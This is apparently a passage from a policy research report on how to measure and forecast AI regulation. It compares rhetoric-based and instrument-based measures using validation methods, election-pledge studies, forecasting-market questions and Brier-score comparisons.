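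Agreement between coders shows that the instructions are clear, but both coders could be measuring the wrong thing. Validation compares the index with evidence that was not used to build it. Abbas and colleagues compared their index with existing ratings of governance. Across 132 jurisdictions, its correlation with Freedom House's score for political freedom was −0.35, so less free countries tended to grant somewhat stronger powers. Its correlation with government effectiveness was close to zero. These results describe where strong powers occur, but they can't validate the index, because neither political freedom nor government effectiveness measures how strict a law is.

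Experts' rankings are a more direct test. A researcher could describe the AI rules and their application in several countries, remove the names, and ask lawyers and compliance officers to rank the countries by how tightly they constrain a developer. The experts shouldn't have seen the index or helped choose its weights. The researcher can then compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

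correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of countries. Suppose the index ranks five countries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the experts rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four countries differ by one place, so the sum of squares is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two random rankings of five countries would agree at least this well about once in 15 tries, so a convincing test needs more countries, or the same countries in several different years. The experts may also recognize a country from its description, so the researcher should ask them to guess the names afterward and report the results without the rankings where they guessed correctly.

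Researchers can use compliance costs to check whether the points are roughly the right size. They could ask companies each year how much they spent complying with AI rules and how much they lost in sales because of the rules. The H20 letter has the largest tightening score in the example, and Nvidia expected billions of dollars in charges from it, so the score and the cost are at least consistent. Companies lobbying against a rule have a reason to exaggerate its costs, and companies may not separate legal work on AI from other legal work. Securities filings are more reliable for large losses, but they leave out small ones.

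Release delays are harder to exaggerate because the dates are public. For each major model, a researcher can record when the developer announced it, when the public could use it in each country, and the developer's stated reason for any delay. If the index is valid, delays should be longer where and when the score for orders restricting models is high. Companies also delay models for technical or commercial reasons, so the researcher should compare the same model in two countries where possible.

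This test would reveal a gap in the illustrative index. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch, but the White House's request for that launch carried no legal penalty, so the request scores 0 for binding force and 0 overall. A researcher could add a level to the binding-force scale, perhaps 0.3, for requests that a company has reason to fear refusing. Because this would change the index to fit GPT-5.6, the researcher would have to test the new scale on other launches.

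## Whether political rhetoric predicts regulation

Instrument-based measures, such as an index of license requirements and contract terms, draw on what a government has issued and how officials apply it. Scoring instruments one by one is slow, and it misses undisclosed orders. Measuring what politicians say about AI is easier, using speeches, announcements, press coverage or mentions of AI in legislatures. Many forecasters rely on rhetoric informally, calling an administration "deregulatory" and lowering their estimate of the chance that it will restrict anyone.

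### Counting and scoring words

The simplest way to measure rhetoric is to count mentions. Stanford HAI searched the records of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence". The phrase came up in 1,889 sessions in 2024, 21.3 percent more than in 2023 and over nine times as many as in 2016. Each session is counted once, so a passing remark counts as much as a day of debate on an AI bill. A legislature that meets more often can also have a higher count without being more interested in AI.

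Spain had by far the most mentions of AI from 2016 to 2024, with 1,200, but passed 11 AI-related laws in that period, compared with 27 in the United States. Stanford HAI finds that countries that discuss AI more tend to pass more laws about it, with Belgium, Portugal and Russia among the exceptions. This correlation is weak evidence that discussion predicts legislation, because legislators have to discuss a bill to pass it. A forecaster would need to know whether mentions rise before legislators introduce a bill.

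Members of Congress proposed 171 AI-related bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Committee reports in the 2023–24 Congress mentioned AI 136 times, up 83.8 percent from the previous Congress. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The Commerce Department stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China by letter in 2025, even though fewer witnesses testified that year than in 2023.

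Researchers can also score the content of speeches and national strategies, for example from −2 for a promise to remove constraints to +2 for a promise to add them. But politicians often promise both, so one coder might give −1 to a speech about winning the AI race while keeping children safe, and another might give it +1. Stanford HAI, which maps the countries that have published AI strategies, advises readers to treat the map as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

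Newspapers are another source. The economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built the best-known index of policy uncertainty in 2016. It is based on the share of articles in ten large US newspapers that contain at least one word from each of three lists, covering the economy, uncertainty and policy. A researcher could build an AI version by replacing the words about the economy with words about AI. But the index wouldn't show whether companies expect more or less regulation, because uncertainty can rise when they expect either a new rule or a repeal.

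### The argument over "deregulation"

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Nelson, a former senior science official in the Biden White House, argues that rhetoric has misled people about US policy. Nelson describes the Trump administration's approach to AI as one of the most interventionist toward any technology in a generation, despite the language of deregulation. One example is the president's December 2025 order against state AI rules. He presented it as removing obstacles, while Nelson sees it as the federal government taking power from the states.

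At a panel a week later, included in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), Nelson listed the tools involved: stakes in companies such as Intel, export controls, visa limits, research funding choices, and attempts to override state law. Nelson called this a rearrangement of regulation. On this view, the new tools lack the public notice, comment periods and court review of ordinary rules, so outsiders find them harder to see and contest. The claim about court review is too broad, since two federal courts later ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, but it fits export controls better.

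One of the two main objections is that the repeals were real, as Nelson accepts. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that policymakers in many countries have embraced dismantling safety oversight because they believe leading in AI will make them secure. Someone who took the administration's rhetoric literally in January 2025 would have been right to expect the end of Biden's executive order, the withdrawal of agency guidance and the collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule.

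The other objection is that helping an industry differs from constraining it. The table sorts Nelson's examples by how they affect AI companies, using the narrow definition of regulation.

| Tool | Effect on AI companies | Under the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in a chipmaker | Brings in money and a government shareholder | Support, apart from any conditions on the deal |
| Export controls | Limit sales abroad | Constraint, which officials can tighten or loosen |
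| Visa limits | Make it harder to hire foreign researchers | Constraint, though not one specific to AI |
| Research funding | Changes which projects go ahead | Support |
| Overriding state laws | Removes state duties if it succeeds | Loosening |

Even export controls were being both tightened and loosened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the new H200 policy as a sign that the government was willing to accept "managed access" by China instead of strict exclusion. The policy took effect on January 15, the day *Science* published Nelson's article.

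Nelson was therefore right that "deregulation" poorly describes how much the government intervened. The evidence available in January was less clear on whether AI developers faced tighter constraints than before. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market was a much better example of tighter constraints than any Nelson had at the time.

### What governments said about exchange rates

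Economists have dealt with a similar gap between what governments say and what they do. A government can fix the value of its currency against another, such as the dollar, let the market set it (a float), or do something in between. For decades, most research relied on the exchange-rate regime each government declared to the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger (2004), in *Classifying exchange rate regimes*, classified countries by how their exchange rates and foreign reserves moved. A central bank that holds its currency steady has to buy and sell reserves, so the exchange rate barely moves while the reserves move a lot. Under a float, the exchange rate moves and the reserves stay fairly stable. For each country and year from 1974 to 2000, they measured the size and variability of exchange-rate changes and the movement in reserves. An algorithm then grouped similar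 cases.

Governments' declared exchange-rate regimes matched their behavior in 65 percent of 3,335 cases, each covering one country in one year. Of the cases in which a government claimed to let its currency float, 54 percent turned out not to be floats.

Classifying countries by behavior also changed an accepted finding. By governments' own declarations, the share of countries with fixed rates fell from 75 percent in 1974 to under half in 2000, and economists saw a steady retreat from fixed rates. By behavior, the share was roughly stable in the 1990s. More governments were fixing their currencies without announcing it, possibly because a public commitment attracts speculators. These "hidden pegs" rose from 12 percent of actual fixed rates in 1982 to 40 percent in 1998, then fell to 19 percent in 2000.

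Governments' declared exchange-rate policies failed to match their behavior in 58 percent of the cases with large movements in exchange rates or reserves, but in only 32 percent of the calmer ones. AI policy may work the same way, since a government can easily keep a promise of light regulation until a model's behavior alarms its security officials.

The exchange-rate precedent has limits. Central banks report exchange rates and reserves every month, whereas export licenses are confidential. Even with this data, Levy-Yeyati and Sturzenegger could not improve on the declared regime in 1,269 of 4,604 cases. They also suspected, but did not show, that their classification would overturn earlier findings that the choice of regime has little effect on economic performance.

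### Election promises

Research on election pledges suggests a stronger link between what politicians say and what they do. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. In the United States, the president's party at least partly kept over 60 percent of its pledges on average.

Across all 12 countries, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. In Britain, where one party held a majority in every case studied, the figure was 86 percent. Promises to leave things as they are were kept most often, at 89 percent. Without them, the overall figure falls to about 56 percent.

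These results apply only to promises that someone can check. Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge if it committed the party to an action or result that a researcher could later confirm. They classed "we support fair treatment for all" as rhetoric and left it out. Coders agreed 93 percent of the time on whether a party had kept a pledge, but their agreement on which statements were pledges averaged only 74 percent.

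US AI policy includes both pledges and rhetoric. The 2024 Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. A promise to "unleash innovation" counts as rhetoric here because almost any policy could be said to fulfill it.

Another limitation of pledge studies is that they measure how often promised actions happen, but not how often actions were promised beforehand, which a forecaster also needs to know. In the terms used earlier for document searches, they estimate precision but not recall. A government could keep every pledge and still regulate in ways no candidate had mentioned, such as by sending a letter to a chipmaker.

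### Direction, timing and form

A forecast can be right about whether the government will tighten or loosen regulation but wrong about when or how. The table compares official statements with what followed.

| Statement | What followed | Direction | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 platform: repeal Biden's AI order | The president revoked it in January 2025 | Right | No date promised | Right |
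| May 2025: BIS will replace the Diffusion Rule | Remote access rule in November 2026 | Right | 18 months later | Right |
| December 2025: H200 sales to China, with a 25 percent share for the government | New license policy and a tariff in January 2026 | Right | Five weeks later | Partly right |
| May 2026: officials consider vetting new models | Voluntary review in June 2026 | Weaker than expected | Within weeks | Wrong, if readers expected a requirement |
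| General promises to free AI from red tape | License requirement for two Anthropic models | Wrong | None given | None given |

Specific statements predicted the direction of regulation well, but its timing and form less well. The vague promise was the worst predictor, and a score for tone would mostly pick up statements like it.

In early June 2026, public signals pointed to voluntary review or a new law. The president issued an order on voluntary review, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the same week, and two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The letter to Anthropic ten days later was neither a voluntary review nor a new law.

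Industry backers of the administration had expected light regulation, but by June some were calling its ad hoc controls worse than Biden's plans. Whether they were right depends on the company. For Anthropic, a letter that forced it to withdraw two products was plainly worse than the quarterly reports the Biden administration had proposed, while a company selling chips to Poland was better off without the Diffusion Rule. A measure of rhetoric can't capture this difference because the administration's rhetoric was the same for both companies.

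### Published forecasts and how they resolved

Forecasting sites have asked many questions about US AI regulation, but these often exclude the kinds of action the government has used most. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which pools estimates from the public, asked whether Congress would enact a law before January 1, 2026, that substantively regulates AI. The law had to name AI and create binding requirements. Executive orders and agency rules under existing law did not count. The final estimate was 1 percent, and no such law passed.

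That was an excellent forecast, and someone who had listened only to the administration's speeches could have made it. But it covers a narrow kind of event, and its accuracy depends on what counts as regulating AI. The question's background text excludes the Take It Down Act because it doesn't directly regulate AI systems. The act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and Stanford HAI lists it among the AI laws of 2025.

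Questions about compute and licensing had similar results. Metaculus, another forecasting site, resolved *US restricts compute before 2026?* as "No." In October 2024, its users gave a 10 percent chance that the US or California would require licenses to train large AI models before 2026, and neither did.

Export controls are harder to forecast because officials can publish a control and never apply it. The Metaculus question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, which covered the period before 2026, had an estimate of 75 percent in December 2024 and 65 percent in September 2025. Between those dates, the US published the Diffusion Rule, which included a control on model weights that it did not enforce. A forecaster who had foreseen this would still have had to guess whether an unenforced control counts as "enacted".

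Estimates can also swing with official announcements. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered chips, cloud computing and model weights. The crowd's probability estimate was about 55 percent on May 9, 2025, four days before BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and was 10 percent in December, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025).

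A later RAND Forecasting Initiative question concerned new export controls on the development of leading AI models between November 2025 and July 2026. A control had to apply broadly, not just to a single country or company, so the letter to Anthropic did not qualify.

After the letter, users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, opened markets that treated such orders in opposite ways. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) requires a statute or final rule and excludes the Anthropic letter by name. An automated trader put the chance at 15 to 18 percent, partly because mandatory licensing would contradict the administration's deregulatory line. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) counts any new binding restriction on a different American model, including a letter to one company. An automated trader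 put the chance there at about 70 percent, because the government had already shown that it would use this power.

The first estimate is based partly on what officials say, and the second mainly on what they have done. The estimates don't contradict each other, because the two markets cover different forms of action.

A third question, written by Metaculus and copied by Manifold, asks whether a 2026 statute or executive order will impose a safety requirement on AI companies because of how capable their models are. Manifold traders gave this a 37 percent chance in January, and traders in a separate Manifold market gave it 26 percent in May. One automated trader had raised its estimate from 12 to 45 percent after reports that the White House was considering a vetting system. An order did follow in June, but it imposed no such requirement.

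| Question | Estimate | Does a letter to one company count? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% at close | No | Did not happen |
| Rule or law for all Mythos-class models in 2026 | 35% in mid-June | No | Open until December 31 |
| Safety requirement by statute or executive order in 2026 | 26% in May | No | Open until December 31 |
| Binding restriction on another US model in 2026 | 52% in mid-June | Yes | Open until December 31 |

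The Manifold prices are rough because few people traded. One bet of 146 units of play money moved the last market from 50 to about 57 percent.

Forecasts of a specific policy can also be partly right. In *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, State of AI reviews its prediction that the president would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI counts the first half as correct because the president signed an order in December 2025. But the order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, which is weaker than a ban, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

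### A fair test

To find out which kind of measure predicts better, researchers could use both to forecast the same events and compare the errors. The results would depend on the events chosen. The rhetoric of a deregulatory government will look like an excellent guide if the events are all federal statutes, but useless if they are all letters to companies. People who favor each kind of measure should therefore agree on a mixed list of events before anyone makes a forecast. The list should include repeals and have separate questions about direction, timing and form.

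The second step is to limit the data to what was public on the forecast date. A forecast dated April 12, 2025 can't use the H20 letter, which was in force but not yet public, and it has to use the tracker editions that existed at the time. If a language model scores the speeches, its training data must end before the forecast date, because otherwise its scores may reflect what happened later.

Researchers then have to convert each measure into probabilities. For each kind of event, they can look at earlier quarters with a similar score and count how often the event followed. If it followed in 3 of 12 such quarters, the forecast is 25 percent. A third set of forecasts should ignore both measures and use only the event's average frequency, so that researchers can check whether either measure predicts better than that average.

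After each quarter, researchers record whether each event happened. They should wait about a year before settling the answers, because some letters become public late. The Brier score then gives the average squared error:

Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² / number of forecasts

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table gives an invented example for one quarter.

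| Event | Rhetoric-based forecast | Instrument-based forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a law binding AI developers | 5% | 10% | No |
| An agency repeals an AI rule | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| The Commerce Department restricts another chip | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| The government forces a company to withdraw a model | 5% | 20% | No |
| New purchasing terms bind AI vendors | 30% | 50% | No |
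| Brier score | 0.155 | 0.124 | |

For the chip restriction, the rhetoric-based forecast has an error of (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the instrument-based one has an error of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. The instrument-based forecasts are more accurate overall, but only because of this event. If the restriction had not happened, the rhetoric-based forecasts would have been more accurate, with a score of 0.035 against 0.164.

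A convincing test would therefore need about 280 independent forecasts, enough for the average gap to reach twice its standard error if the differences are as large and as uneven as those in the table. One country with five events a quarter would take 14 years to produce that many. Ten such countries would take about a year and a half, but their results would not be fully independent because governments copy one another.

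This is also why the letter to Anthropic does little to settle which measure predicts better. Suppose the rhetoric-based measure had given a 5 percent chance each quarter that the government would force a model off the market, and the instrument-based measure had given 20 percent. In the quarter when it happened, their squared errors would be 0.9025 and 0.64, an advantage of 0.2625 for the instrument-based measure. In each quarter when it didn't happen, the rhetoric-based measure would have an advantage of 0.0375, so seven such quarters would cancel the difference exactly.

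The 20 percent is generous, too. Before June 2026, the government had never used an export control in this way, so an instrument-based forecast might also have been close to zero. People chose this episode as a test only after it surprised them. Someone who instead chose January 2025, when the president revoked Biden's order as his party had promised, would conclude from one event that political promises predict AI policy very well.
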